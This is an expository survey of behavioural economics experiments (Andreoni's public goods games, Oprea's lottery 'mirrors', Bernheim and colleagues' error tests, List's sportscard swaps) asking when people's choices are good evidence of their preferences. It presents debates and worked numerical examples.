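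Bröder and Newell report that in the original analysis, people who had learned to weigh the clues were, if anything, more likely to persist with their routine than people who had learned take-the-best. The two analyses may differ on who persists because Bröder and Schiffer compared take-the-best with several ways of weighing the clues, which gave weighing more chances to fit someone's choices, whereas Rieskamp allowed only one. Researchers can't see a rule directly, so what they find depends partly on which rules they look for. In both analyses, many people persisted with a routine after it had stopped being the best one.

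Bröder and Schiffer think that people work out a sensible rule when they first meet a task, then follow it without checking whether it still works. Rieskamp thinks that one gradual learning process explains both halves of the experiment. The hint made little difference, which counts slightly against the idea that people had merely stopped checking. But people also changed their choices faster than Rieskamp's basic theory predicted. When he added forgetting, the theory matched the average pace better but was no better at predicting individual choices. For 90 of the 120 participants, the improvement was too small to justify the added complexity.

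Seeing other people's choices may help people abandon an old habit more than a hint does. In the experiments in *Has The World Changed?*, participants learned to prefer one of four decks of cards, and then the payoffs changed. They tended strongly to stay with their usual deck despite bad results. This tendency was weaker when they played alongside someone who was secretly working for the experimenters and mostly chose correctly. If participants had stayed because they liked the deck, the other player's success should not have mattered much, unless they also liked to fit in.

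A routine can still serve a person's values when it no longer earns the most money. Someone who finds the game dull may rather give up a few pence than make the effort to rethink the routine. Experimenters could test this by raising the stakes. A person who was deliberately saving effort should reconsider once keeping the routine meant giving up much more money, while someone who hadn't noticed that another rule paid better might carry on.

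### An expectation that looks like a taste for risk

People in the market experiments carried over a way of choosing. People can also carry over a belief about how the world works, and an observer unaware of the belief may mistake it for a preference.

Large prizes are usually harder to win than small ones. In *Exploiting risk–reward structures in decision making under uncertainty*, Leuker, Pachur and colleagues studied whether people learn such links and use them when nobody tells them the odds. Across three experiments with 352 participants, they first had people choose between gambles or put prices on them. Larger prizes were less likely for some participants, more likely for others, and unrelated to the odds for the rest. The researchers didn't mention the pattern or ask participants to look for one.

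Participants then chose between a sure amount and an unknown chance of winning twice as much, such as 50 for certain or a "?" chance of 100. Someone who only wants to win as much as possible on average should gamble whenever she thinks the chance is above 50%. Suppose one such person has learned that the chance of winning falls steadily from 100% for a prize of nothing to zero for a prize of 1,000, and another has learned the reverse:

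| Choice | Expects large prizes to be rare | Expects large prizes to be common |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for sure, or a "?" chance of 200 | thinks 80%, gambles | thinks 20%, takes the 100 |
| 400 for sure, or a "?" chance of 800 | thinks 20%, takes the 400 | thinks 80%, gambles |

Neither person cares about risk. But an observer who assumed that both thought the chance was 50% would conclude that the first likes risk when the stakes are small and avoids it when they are large, and that the second does the opposite.

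Leuker and colleagues found a similar but less consistent pattern. In their first experiment, with 62 people, those who had learned that large prizes were rare gambled more often on small prizes than on large ones. Those who had seen no link between the size of a prize and its likelihood mostly took the sure amount, whatever the size of the prize. In the second experiment, with 90 people, those who had learned that large prizes were common gambled more often as the prizes grew, and did so 59% of the time for the largest. In the same experiment, those who had learned that large prizes were rare did not choose very differently from those who had seen no link, although the people who had learned this most strongly tended to follow it.

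Two further results suggest that the training changed people's beliefs rather than their attitude to risk. When Leuker and colleagues stated the odds, the groups treated the same gambles similarly. They differed only when they had to guess them. People also seemed to have learned a general rule. They could not tell gambles they had seen from new ones, but they tended to say they had seen a gamble if it fitted the pattern they were used to.

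The effect was limited in the third experiment, which had 200 participants. They priced bets on whether the temperature in Berlin on a given August day had fallen within a certain range, so they already had some idea of the odds. What they had learned about prizes affected their later choices only if the researchers had shown them the odds during training, and then only for small prizes. It didn't affect their choices about the weather in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, which wasn't part of the training.

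In the first two experiments, participants had good reason to carry the belief over, because the researchers had told them the new gambles resembled the earlier ones. Leuker and colleagues describe the participants' choices as sensible bets on how the environment works, but those choices did not reliably show people's attitude to risk. The preference for sure amounts may partly reflect a real dislike of unknown odds. In the first experiment, people took the sure amount about four times in five, and those who had seen no link did so even when the prize was small and they thought they had a better chance of winning it.

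### Amounts people are used to seeing

Someone who walks out of a dark room into bright light can hardly see for a moment because her eyes are still adjusted to the dark. Neuroscientists explain this with efficient coding, the principle that the brain uses its limited resources to perceive most precisely what it encounters most often. *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice* (Frydman and Jin, 2022) tested whether the same principle applies to sums of money. If it does, people should distinguish $20 from $21 more easily when they have recently seen many amounts close to $20.

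In Frydman and Jin's first experiment, 150 people each made 600 choices between a sure amount and a 50% chance of a larger prize. For half of the choices, the sure amounts ranged from $8 to $12 and the prizes from $16 to $24. For the other half, the ranges were three times as wide, from $4 to $16 and from $8 to $32. Thirty pairs of amounts appeared in both halves so that identical choices could be compared. Frydman and Jin reported in a 2020 draft that an extra dollar on the sure amount made people 18.6 percentage points more likely to take it in the narrow range, but only 13.7 points in the wide one.

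Under the Boltzmann rule, people in the wide range had a lower β. The evidence from a close choice grows roughly with the square of β, so a close choice in the wide range would give an observer only about 54% as much evidence as the same choice in the narrow range.

A follow-up task supports the idea that the difference comes from perception. People had to say whether one number was larger or smaller than another, which has a right answer regardless of taste. They were faster and more accurate with numbers they had seen more often.

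In the second experiment, Frydman and Jin varied how often 200 online participants saw large prizes. They report that participants took more risks when they were used to large prizes, and they attribute this to participants perceiving more clearly what the gamble could pay. An economist who saw only the choices might have thought that the participants' appetite for risk had grown.

Hertel, Igan and Smith (2023), in *On the dynamics of the responses in Frydman and Jin (2022)*, reanalysed the data and disagreed with both conclusions. They imagine someone who has to guess each number in a random series and always guesses the one that came up last. The average of his guesses will approach the true average, so a researcher who looked only at averages might think he had learned which numbers to expect, even though his guessing never improves. They argue that researchers who want to show learning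 have to show that behaviour changes with experience.

In Hertel and colleagues' first experiment, people in the narrow range did not become more sensitive to the amounts over time, and may have been most sensitive in the first 30 choices. Sensitivity seemed to depend on the choice immediately before. People were less sensitive the further the new amounts were from the previous ones, and successive amounts were naturally further apart in the wide range. Once the researchers allowed for this distance, the range itself no longer had a statistically significant effect on sensitivity.

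This is a good reason to doubt that people had learned the range of amounts. On either account, though, they were less sensitive to identical amounts in the wide range, so their choices there were weaker evidence of what they wanted. The accounts disagree about what makes an amount familiar. If Frydman and Jin are right that people get used to a range of amounts, one odd offer should have little effect on them, but if Hertel and colleagues are right, a single very different offer could make the next choice less reliable.

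In their criticism of the second experiment, they first looked only at the 300 choices people made before the mix of prizes changed. On the choices designed for comparison, people used to large prizes gambled 77% of the time and the others 75%, which is not a significant difference. These figures leave out the data that Frydman and Jin had excluded under rules they set in advance. With those data included, the figures were 65% and 70%, so people used to large prizes took fewer risks. The reported increase in risk taking therefore depends on choices people made after the mix changed.

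Hertel and colleagues also found that people were less sensitive to large prizes when they saw them often, the opposite of what efficient coding predicts. This second finding is weaker because the prizes in those choices ranged only from $7.13 to $7.99, which leaves little room to measure sensitivity. When they included every prize above $5.50 and similar sure amounts, the estimates were in the opposite direction, though none was significant at the usual level.

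In a later study of probabilities, *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, Frydman and Jin (2023) answer part of the objection by measuring what people had come to expect. They showed one group lotteries with middling odds and another group lotteries with extreme odds. The groups began with similar expectations about the odds they would see, but after only 15 lotteries their expectations clearly differed. Both groups then valued various chances of winning $25, where each extra percentage point is worth 25 cents on average. In the middle of the range, people used to middling odds valued an extra point at 30 cents, and people used to extreme odds valued it at 18 cents.

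Expectations also differed within each group, and people were more sensitive to the odds they had said were likely. These expectations still predicted how people valued lotteries 15 rounds later, which is hard to explain if they were reacting only to the last thing they had seen. The result suggests that the weight a person gives to a probability is not a fixed taste, since a few minutes of different lotteries can change it. It doesn't settle what happened in the earlier experiments, which were about amounts of money.

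Familiar amounts could affect choices through disappointment as well as misperception. Someone who has been offered prizes of about $7 all morning may find $3 disappointing, even if she perceives it accurately. If she cares about avoiding disappointment, her greater willingness to gamble reflects one of her values. Similarly, whether Sugden's competition winner gambled depended on whether she already thought of the €100 as hers.

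### Cooperation learned somewhere else

People meet their neighbours and colleagues repeatedly, so they often benefit from being helpful. David Rand and his colleagues' social heuristics hypothesis is that people turn behaviour that works in everyday life into a habit, then follow it in unusual situations, such as a single anonymous game with a stranger, unless they stop to think about whether it fits.

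Suppose two people play a game in which each can pay €1 to give the other €3, and each will keep paying until the other fails to, then stop for good. If both pay, each gains €2 a round. A player who keeps her €1 is €1 better off in that round but loses €2 in every later one. If there is always a 75% chance of another round, she can expect three more, so she saves €1 and loses €6. If the chance is 10%, she can expect about a ninth of a round, so she loses about 22 cents. A selfish player would therefore pay in the first case but not in the second.

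In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had some participants play repeated games that were likely to continue, which rewarded cooperation, while others played repeated games that usually ended quickly. Everyone then played one-shot games, in which nobody could gain by building a partner's goodwill. Participants who came from the environment that rewarded cooperation were more generous in these games.

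People's generosity in the one-shot games depended partly on which games they had played beforehand. This is good evidence that some apparent altruism in one-shot games comes from habit, though it doesn't show how much. A researcher who saw only the one-shot games would probably have treated that generosity as a measure of how much people cared about others.

The first set of games may also have changed what people expected of each other. Someone who wants to be fair to fair people will give more after meeting a dozen cooperative partners than after meeting a dozen selfish ones. Her values are the same in both cases, and each choice expresses them accurately given what she believes about her partner. An experimenter could separate this from habit by telling her, before she chooses, what her partner has already done. If she had only been acting on her expectations, her earlier games should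 then no longer affect her choice.

The Orma, a herding people in Kenya, brought a much older habit to a public goods game. In this game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping her own money. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues report that Orma players likened the game to *harambee*, the collections that Kenyan villages hold to pay for shared projects such as a school.

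An Orma player may have been following the rule for *harambee*, a village collection in which neighbours notice who gives and everyone benefits from the school, even though the game had no school. An observer who knew nothing about *harambee* might have taken her contribution as a measure of her general concern for other people. But it is weak evidence of how she would treat strangers in a setting that didn't remind her of a collection at home.

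But she may believe in the rule. She may think that people should contribute when their community asks, and see the game as another occasion for doing so. Her contribution would then be good evidence of a value, although a different one from the general kindness the observer thought he was measuring. Unlike a player who gives because she has misunderstood the payoffs, she would not want her money back once someone explained them. An experimenter could also make the contributions secret and point out that no village project depends on them. If she still gave as much, he would have better reason to think she was acting on a principle and not just doing what people do at a collection.

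## Experiments that separate misunderstanding from preference

Economists have argued for decades about how many people who give in public goods games want to help and how many have misunderstood the payoffs. More recently they have debated a similar question about people who seem to dislike risk, and have begun to compare ways of telling misunderstanding from preference.

### Kindness and confusion

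Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to measure how much of the giving in a public goods game came from kindness and how much from confusion. The 120 participants, all economics students, played ten rounds in groups of five, and he reshuffled the groups every round so that nobody could build a reputation. Each student had 60 tokens a round. A token she kept earned her one cent, while a token she put in a shared pot earned half a cent for everyone in the group, including her. Giving a token cost her half a cent and earned the other four players two cents in total. A student who cared only about her own money should have given nothing, whatever she expected the others to do.

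Under these ordinary rules, students gave 56% of their tokens in the first round and 27% in the last. Andreoni paid a second set of students according to how their earnings ranked within their group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving nothing was still the best way to earn money, but players could no longer all gain by cooperating, because one could move up only if another moved down. Anyone who still gave had probably misunderstood. Hearing about ranks might itself change how people play, so a third set of students learned their ranks but earned money in the ordinary way. These are the percentages who gave at least one token:

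| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 80% | 75% | 55% |
| Told their rank, paid in the ordinary way | 90% | 65% | 35% |
| Paid by rank | 65% | 20% | 7.5% |

In the first round, 65% of students gave something when rank determined their pay, compared with 80% under ordinary rules. Andreoni attributes 65/80, or 81%, of the ordinary first-round giving to confusion. By the last round, that share had fallen to 14%. He attributes the difference between the second and third rows to kindness, because the students in those rows differed only in how he paid them. Averaged over the ten rounds, a third of the giving came from confusion and at least 43% from kindness, and the rest could have come from either.

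These estimates could be wrong in either direction. Payment by rank is one more rule to understand, so it may have confused some students who would have coped with the ordinary game. One student who was paid by rank gave away all his tokens in the later rounds to give the others a chance, and Andreoni's method counts him as confused. But competing for rank may also have helped students see that giving nothing paid best, in which case the ordinary game involved more confusion than Andreoni estimated. Neither problem is likely to explain the whole fall from 81% to 14%. An observer judging how generous these students were should have given much less weight to their first choices than to their later ones.

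A more direct way to rule out kindness is to replace the other players with computers and tell the participant so. Houser and Kurzban did this in 2002 in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, later found that people who played with computers divided into the same types as people who played with each other. One common type is the conditional cooperator, who gives more when others give more, and whom researchers usually consider fair-minded. In that study, conditional cooperators were more likely than free-riders to misunderstand the game. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that about half of the people playing with computers were conditional cooperators, much as in ordinary games, even though nobody else could benefit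 from what they gave and all of them had answered questions meant to ensure that they understood the instructions.

If people start out confused about the game, they should give less as they see what giving costs them. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that contributions fell most when people could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see what others gave. Burton-Chellew and West reach the same conclusion from 237 published games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*. Andreoni had suggested instead that contributions fell in the later rounds because students who understood the game gave out of kindness at first, then gave up when others did not reciprocate.

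Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* that contributions mostly express real concern for others. They suggest that people who give to computers may be following a social norm, much as an Orma player might follow the rule for *harambee* in a game that involves no school. Their participants had to answer a quiz on the payoffs correctly before playing, and afterwards no more than 4% seemed to misunderstand the game. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* also provides evidence against confusion, because telling some participants which strategies would earn the most for themselves and for the group made no statistically significant difference to what they gave.

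The two sides measure understanding differently. Wang and colleagues asked how much a player should give to maximise her own benefit if the others have given 30 units. Burton-Chellew and colleagues had asked whether the amount that earns a player the most in a single round depends on what the others give. It doesn't, because giving nothing always earns the most. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the participants in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments got this second question wrong, even after passing the quiz.

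Strømland and colleagues suggest that some people think their own gift can influence what others give in the same round. In Andreoni's game, a token cost its giver half a cent, and every extra token from someone else earned her half a cent. If she believed that each token she gave would lead the others to give more than one extra, she would give to make money. An observer could not tell from her gift whether she cared about the other players. She could still answer Wang and colleagues' question correctly, because the question holds the others' gifts fixed.

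Wang and colleagues argue in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation. This is sensible advice, but hard to put into practice. In an online experiment in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, 43% of people who read short instructions understood both what was best for them and what was best for the group, compared with only 32% of those who read longer instructions with numerical examples.

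The wording of the instructions may provide better evidence about why people give to computers. *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) cites an earlier finding that people gave less to computers when contributions were called donations instead of investments. If people were following a norm of generosity, the word "donation" should have made them give more, if anything. "Investment" suggests a profit, so some of them probably gave because they expected one. Andreoni's instructions also described the pot as an investment.

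People who give to others may still care about them, but these results mean that the amount they give is a poor measure of how much they care. The difference between what people give to humans and what they give to computers would be a better measure, although it would leave out anyone who gives to both on principle.

### Lotteries without risk

Andreoni noticed that a confused player in his game could err only by giving too much, because nobody could give less than zero. The errors therefore looked like kindness and did not average out. A student who chose a number of tokens at random would have given half of them on average, close to what students gave in the first round. Players who do not choose at random may still give something because they avoid extreme options. Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* describes work by Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues, who argue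 that this reluctance could explain much apparent cooperation.

The same problem affects experiments on risk, where people name prices on a scale with a top and a bottom. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning and undervalue large ones, and they do the reverse with losses. These findings are the main support for prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Some economists think the pattern reflects people's real attitudes to risk.

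Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk. He asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, for example, 10 boxes held $25 and the other 90 held nothing. When the set was a lottery, he would pay the contents of one box chosen at random, so the person had a 10% chance of $25. When it was what he called a mirror, he would pay the average of all 100 boxes, so the person would get exactly $2.50. He measured how much people valued a set by having them choose between it and a sure amount that rose in one-dollar steps, and noting where they switched.

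Everyone should value this mirror at $2.50, whatever their attitude to risk. Yet on average, people overvalued mirrors with a few full boxes and undervalued mirrors with many, roughly as much as they did with lotteries. People whose lottery valuations were further from the average payout also tended to value mirrors less accurately. Oprea concluded that the pattern in lotteries comes largely from mistakes people make when an option is hard to value. If he is right, policymakers shouldn't treat the pattern as evidence of how much risk people want to take.

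Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed his data in 2025, and Simonsohn described the results on the blog Data Colada. They found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions about lotteries and mirrors. Among the other 25%, the median value for a mirror was what it paid, while the median values for lotteries followed prospect theory. The people who understood best therefore seemed to treat the two differently.

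Participants in Oprea's experiments showed other signs of confusion. Twenty-one percent gave answers such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among those who made no errors on the comprehension questions, 12% gave such answers.

### How random answers imitate a preference

Some participants may have mistaken mirrors for lotteries. But Simonsohn also points out that careless answers can produce the pattern without any such belief. Suppose four people in five value each mirror correctly, and the fifth picks an amount between $0 and $25 at random. Her answers average $12.50. For the mirror with 10 full boxes, the group's average is therefore

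0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50.

| Full boxes | Correct value | Average answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| 90 | $22.50 | $20.50 | $22.50 |

Suppose four people in five value a lottery at its average payout and the fifth picks a value at random. On average, the group would seem to treat a 10% chance as 18% and a 90% chance as 82%. An observer might conclude that people like risk when a prize is unlikely and dislike it when a prize is likely, although nobody in the group has either taste. Random errors in choosing from a menu may cancel if they favour no dish. But when people value a 10% chance of $25 on a scale from $0 to $25, nine-tenths of the scale lies above the average payout of $2.50, so most of the errors are too high.

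The median is less sensitive to careless answers. In this example, it would stay at $2.50 until more than five in nine people answered at random, so it is a good guide to what a careful person would say, but not to how many people are careless.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects to using the median for this reason. On average, the same 25% of participants still overvalued and undervalued mirrors in the way prospect theory describes. About three-quarters of their wrong answers were in that direction, and people who made larger errors on mirrors still valued lotteries further from their average payout.

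This is good evidence that people still made mistakes, but not good evidence of why. Someone who chose amounts at random for mirrors with 10, 25, 75 and 90 full boxes would err in the direction of prospect theory 82.5% of the time. She would also give similar answers for mirrors and lotteries, so a mixture of careful and careless people could produce the correlation too. Oprea accepts that careless or random answers may be part of the explanation. He counts them among the shortcuts people use when a valuation is difficult, so he thinks much of the disagreement may be about words.

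He also denies that three-quarters of his participants were confused when they began valuing boxes. The questions were meant to teach the rules, and participants had to correct each wrong answer before going on. The error rate fell by more than half over the mirror questions. Only 12% of all errors were both on the last question and of the kind someone would make by confusing mirrors with lotteries.

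One way to reduce the problem is to give people only two options. Someone who chooses at random between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25 will gamble half the time. She will also gamble half the time when choosing between $22.50 for sure and a 90% chance of $25, so her carelessness can't make her look keener on unlikely prizes. In Wu's experiment of this kind, people gambled more on unlikely gains than on likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. However, only about half of them took the 10% lottery, so most people did not clearly prefer long shots.

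Wakker (2025) raises a different objection in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*. He accepts that people can make the same errors with and without risk, but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky themselves called some of the theory's consequences unacceptable as a standard for good choices. They based it on general features of perception, such as noticing changes more than absolute levels, so they would have expected to find the same features in riskless choices.

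Wakker argues that part of the trouble is that Oprea uses "preferences" to mean values, while most economists use it to mean whatever people's choices reveal. Prospect theory can describe the revealed preferences correctly even if they are a bad guide to values, and it may even help an observer recover those values. An observer who knows that someone treats a 10% chance as 18% can allow for this when interpreting her choices, just as an observer who knows about a gambler's fallacy can still work out which berries she prefers.

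### Three tests on the same choices

Bernheim and colleagues compared three ways of detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 people made 20 choices each, some of them between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. The sure amount was always a dollar more or a dollar less than the gamble's average payoff, so someone trying to maximize their average winnings would have taken the sure amount half the time. People took it about three-quarters of the time.

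Other choices tested a pattern called the common ratio effect. Suppose someone takes $14 for sure over a 50% chance of $30. The experimenters then divide both chances by five, so she chooses between a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30. This is like making the original choice before a draw that leaves her with nothing four times in five. Standard theory implies that if she would want the $14 after surviving the draw, she should choose it beforehand too. But people were about 15 percentage points less likely to choose the safer option when both chances were reduced.

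Either pattern could reflect a real attitude to risk or a mistake. For the first test, documented misunderstanding, Bernheim and colleagues asked people to fill in a table with the chance and value of every outcome. For the second, low confidence, they asked people to rate their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. For the third, matching error patterns, they used riskless versions of the same choices. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, such as $30 × 0.5, so one option was worth more than the other. If people's mistakes there resembled their choices between lotteries, the researchers would count the lottery choices as mistakes too.

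| Test | What Bernheim and colleagues found | What seems to be the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Documented misunderstanding | People filled in 11% of lottery tables wrongly. They took the sure amount 75% of the time when the tables were right and 67% when they were wrong. | Neither pattern |
| Low confidence | People put their confidence below 50 for 11% of lottery choices. They took the safer option in 43% of these and 78% of the others. | Not being cautious |
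| Matching error patterns | People took the "safe" option in 64% of riskless choices, when it was the better one only half the time. | Being cautious |

An analyst who discarded low-confidence choices would therefore find people even more cautious than he had thought. One who relied on the match between lottery and riskless choices would conclude that their caution was an error, and might try to talk them out of it. The two tests also gave different results for the common ratio effect, which reversed among people with low confidence but was almost as strong in the riskless choices as in the lotteries.

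### Why the tests disagree

The table-filling test can detect only misunderstandings that the analyst has thought to ask about. Riskless choices have a right answer, so Bernheim and colleagues could use them to check how many errors the test missed. People who filled in both tables correctly chose the larger amount 97% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made an error. But about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people whose tables were right. Many of them seem to have doubted their arithmetic and chosen the option that didn't require any. The test probably misses more errors in lotteries, where people must do more than compare two numbers.

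The confidence test goes wrong because people can lack confidence for reasons that have nothing to do with choosing badly. In a second experiment, 600 people rated eight possible reasons for not being completely confident:

| Reasons to suspect a poor choice | Other reasons |
|---|---|
| She may have misunderstood the options | She sees more than one right way to think about the choice |
| She may have misapplied her own criteria | She doesn't know how she will feel about the outcome |
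| She hadn't thought through what she wanted | The option she chose is risky |
| She used a mental shortcut | She likes the two options almost equally |

For choices between lotteries, people gave their highest rating to a reason involving doubt about the decision itself only 22% of the time. Half the time, they gave it to the riskiness of the option they had chosen. Similarly, a traveller ordering tripe for the first time might report low confidence because she has no idea whether she will enjoy it, even if she thinks that trying it is the right decision. For riskless choices, people chose a reason involving doubt about the decision 52% of the time, so the same answer to the confidence question means different things in different tasks. Bernheim and colleagues also asked people how certain they were that they had made their best decision given their preferences and information. This more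 precise question produced much the same results.

Unlike the first test, the matching test can detect errors that nobody thought to ask about. But it requires riskless choices that look like lotteries, and people sometimes mistake them for lotteries. When people filled in tables before making riskless choices, they described the options as risky 12% of the time. In those cases they took the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they knew there was no risk. They may have been expressing their real attitude to risk, even though the choice didn't involve any.

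Reminding people that the riskless task involved no risk removed much of the resemblance between their riskless and lottery choices. In one follow-up experiment with a format close to Oprea's, people who got the reminder chose the "safe" option in 53% of riskless choices and 76% of lottery choices. If a shared error had caused both patterns, making the riskless task clearer should probably have weakened both. Some resemblance remained in other versions, which Bernheim and colleagues attribute partly to people's distrust of their own calculations. People who avoid an option because their arithmetic may be wrong could make the same choices as people who dislike risk, but that wouldn't imply that disliking risk is a mistake.

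In reply to his critics, Oprea suggested that people who fail comprehension questions are inattentive, and so take the same shortcuts with lotteries and mirrors. If so, people who made no comprehension errors should have been less cautious about lotteries. In Bernheim and colleagues' main experiment they were slightly more cautious, taking the sure amount 77% of the time compared with 71% for the others. In Oprea's own data, however, people who made errors followed prospect theory more strongly with lotteries too. Oprea also argued that correcting people's answers removed their confusion, but in Bernheim and colleagues' experiment, people who had needed correction were still more likely to misunderstand the riskless choices later.

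### Which choices to discard

An analyst who wants to know what people value can discard choices that seem to be mistakes and rely on the rest. Bernheim and colleagues think discarding sound choices is a bigger concern than missing mistakes. Another test can catch mistakes that the first one missed, so a test that misses many is still useful if the choices it flags really are mistakes. Governments may also use such tests to justify overruling people's free choices, which calls for a high standard of proof.

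Suppose an analyst has three tests that each miss half of the improvable choices but never flag a sound one. If the tests err independently, together they miss only one in eight improvable choices. But if each test also wrongly flags a fifth of the sound choices, discarding every choice that any test flags would remove almost half of the sound ones.

Wrongly discarding choices can also bias the remaining sample. Imagine 100 people who all choose what is best for them, 50 by gambling and 50 by taking a sure amount. Bernheim and colleagues estimate that 50% of people who gamble lack complete confidence mainly because the option they chose is risky, compared with 26% of people who take the sure amount. An analyst who discarded the choices of everyone who lacked confidence for this reason would keep 25 gamblers and 37 others, and would conclude that 60% of people prefer the sure amount, when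 only half do.

The best reason to discard a novice's choice is evidence that she misunderstood a fact on which it depended. In the riskless tasks, leaving out every choice with an incorrect table would have discarded 23% of the data and cut the share of wrong choices from 11% to about 3.5%. Most of the discarded choices were correct, but Bernheim and colleagues don't consider this a problem, because someone who misunderstands her options can only pick the better one by luck.

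Analysts need to choose carefully which questions they use to test understanding. If they ask only how much a player should give when the others have given 30 units, they will miss people who think their gifts influence the others. If they ask everyone for a lottery's average payout, they may wrongly discard people who understand the lottery but don't care about averages. Asking about the current choice is also better than relying on an earlier quiz, since people may have learned from their errors or become confused again. Asking before people choose can also reduce mistakes. People who filled in the tables before choosing made the wrong riskless choice 11% of the time, compared with 24% for people who filled them in afterwards, while choices between lotteries hardly differed.

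Low confidence in a choice is a reason to ask, for example, whether the person is unsure what the options are. If she is, Bernheim and colleagues think it may be right to exclude her choice. If she is unsure only about how the options will turn out, her choice should stay. People are often confident about things they have misunderstood, so high confidence is not a reason to keep a choice. If a choice resembles a known mistake, the analyst still needs evidence that the same misunderstanding caused both.

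Discarding people who misunderstand can also bias the results, because those who remain may have different values. Banki and colleagues' most careful analysis left out three-quarters of Oprea's participants, and people who answer every comprehension question correctly may differ from the rest in how much risk they like. If 40 of 100 new players misunderstand a public goods game, an economist who drops them will learn only how generous the other 60 are. He could instead explain the payoffs to all 100, check that they understand, and let them choose again. He would need to word the explanation carefully, because players who have just heard that giving nothing earns the most may think he wants them to give nothing.

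## Field studies of experts and novices

Economists have compared novices with people who have spent years trading collectables, picking shares or dispensing medicines, to see whether long experience makes choices a better guide to values. This experience is more realistic than the half hour of practice a laboratory can give. However, people usually choose it for themselves, so someone who has traded baseball cards for ten years may have been unusual before she started.

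### Swapping souvenirs

The economist John List dealt in sportscards as a student. He noticed that new traders were nervous about swapping, and that he lost his own reluctance within a few months. For an experiment published in 2003, he went to a show where collectors and dealers trade sports memorabilia. He gave each person who filled in a survey one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and then offered to swap it for the other.

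About half of the people should accept a swap, even if one souvenir is much more popular. Suppose 70 of 100 collectors prefer souvenir A, and List gives A to 50 people and B to the other 50. Then 15 of the people with A and 35 of the people with B want to swap, which is 50 out of 100. The total would be the same for any other split of tastes.

Only 3 of the 44 inexperienced collectors (6.8%) swapped, compared with 14 of the 30 collectors who made at least six trades a month (46.7%) and about 45% of professional dealers. The tendency to keep what one has been given more often than one would choose it afresh, called the endowment effect, was strong among the novices and nearly absent among the experienced traders.

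These figures give a rough idea of how much less a novice's choice should count. If 22 of the 44 novices were given the souvenir they liked less, at least 19 of them went home with it. Suppose an observer thinks at first that a collector is equally likely to prefer either souvenir, and assumes that everyone who swapped preferred the other one. If he sees a novice keep her souvenir, he should be only 54% sure that she prefers it, compared with 94% for an experienced collector. A novice who swaps gives him much better evidence, because she must have wanted the other souvenir enough to overcome her reluctance.

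The assumption that people were right to swap matters because about 15 of thirty people would also swap if they decided by tossing a coin. A swap rate near half shows that owning a souvenir no longer affects what people choose, but it doesn't show that they are choosing what they like. To check this, an experimenter could let a separate group choose between the souvenirs without owning either. If 70% of that group took souvenir A, and experienced traders also choose what they like, about 70% of the traders should go home with A whichever souvenir they started with, compared with about half if they tossed a coin.

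### Learning or selection

Experienced collectors might swap more because trading has taught them something, or because people who don't mind swapping are the ones who keep trading. About a year later, List retested some of the same people and found that those who had traded more in the meantime had become more willing to swap. This helps rule out fixed differences between people as the explanation. But a collector who lost her reluctance for some other reason would also have traded more that year, so the extra trading could be a result of the change.

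The obvious solution is to assign experience at random. List (2011), in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, did this with 60 people at a show near Chicago who normally made no trades. After a first swapping test in September, he gave half of them about $25 worth of cards and memorabilia, which local dealers had helped him choose so that dealers would want them. Each trade earned these people a ticket in a $500 lottery. He repeated the test with different souvenirs in December and February.

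| Swapped their souvenir | Encouraged to trade | Not encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| September | 10% (3 of 30) | 13% (4 of 30) |
| December | 34% (10 of 29) | 11% (3 of 28) |
| February | 55% (16 of 29) | 21% (6 of 29) |

This is much better evidence that trading changes people, because List chose at random whom to encourage. He worried that the February figure was above 50%, but that could easily be luck. If 29 people each decided by tossing a coin, 16 or more would swap over a third of the time. A more serious worry, which he also raised, is that people who had spent five months earning lottery tickets for trading may have thought he wanted them to trade, or got used to saying yes. He could have checked this by giving the other group tickets for something else they did at the show, such as asking dealers about prices.

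Experience also affects the prices people name. In a 2004 study, List found that experienced traders asked about $17 less than novices to give something up, but offered only $2 to $4 more to get it. If the experienced traders' prices are right, the novices' selling prices were the main problem. List suggests that novices overestimate how much they will mind losing the thing, and offers a formula for correcting their prices:

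true value = (17 × buying price + 3 × selling price) / 20.

For a novice who would pay $10 for a card but wouldn't sell it for less than $30, this approach gives $13. He says it needs much more research before anyone adopts it. The approach also assumes that experience reveals what things were worth to people all along. If traders' valuations instead move towards the prices they see, as the shaping hypothesis holds, $13 may be only a forecast of what the novice would say after a few years of trading.

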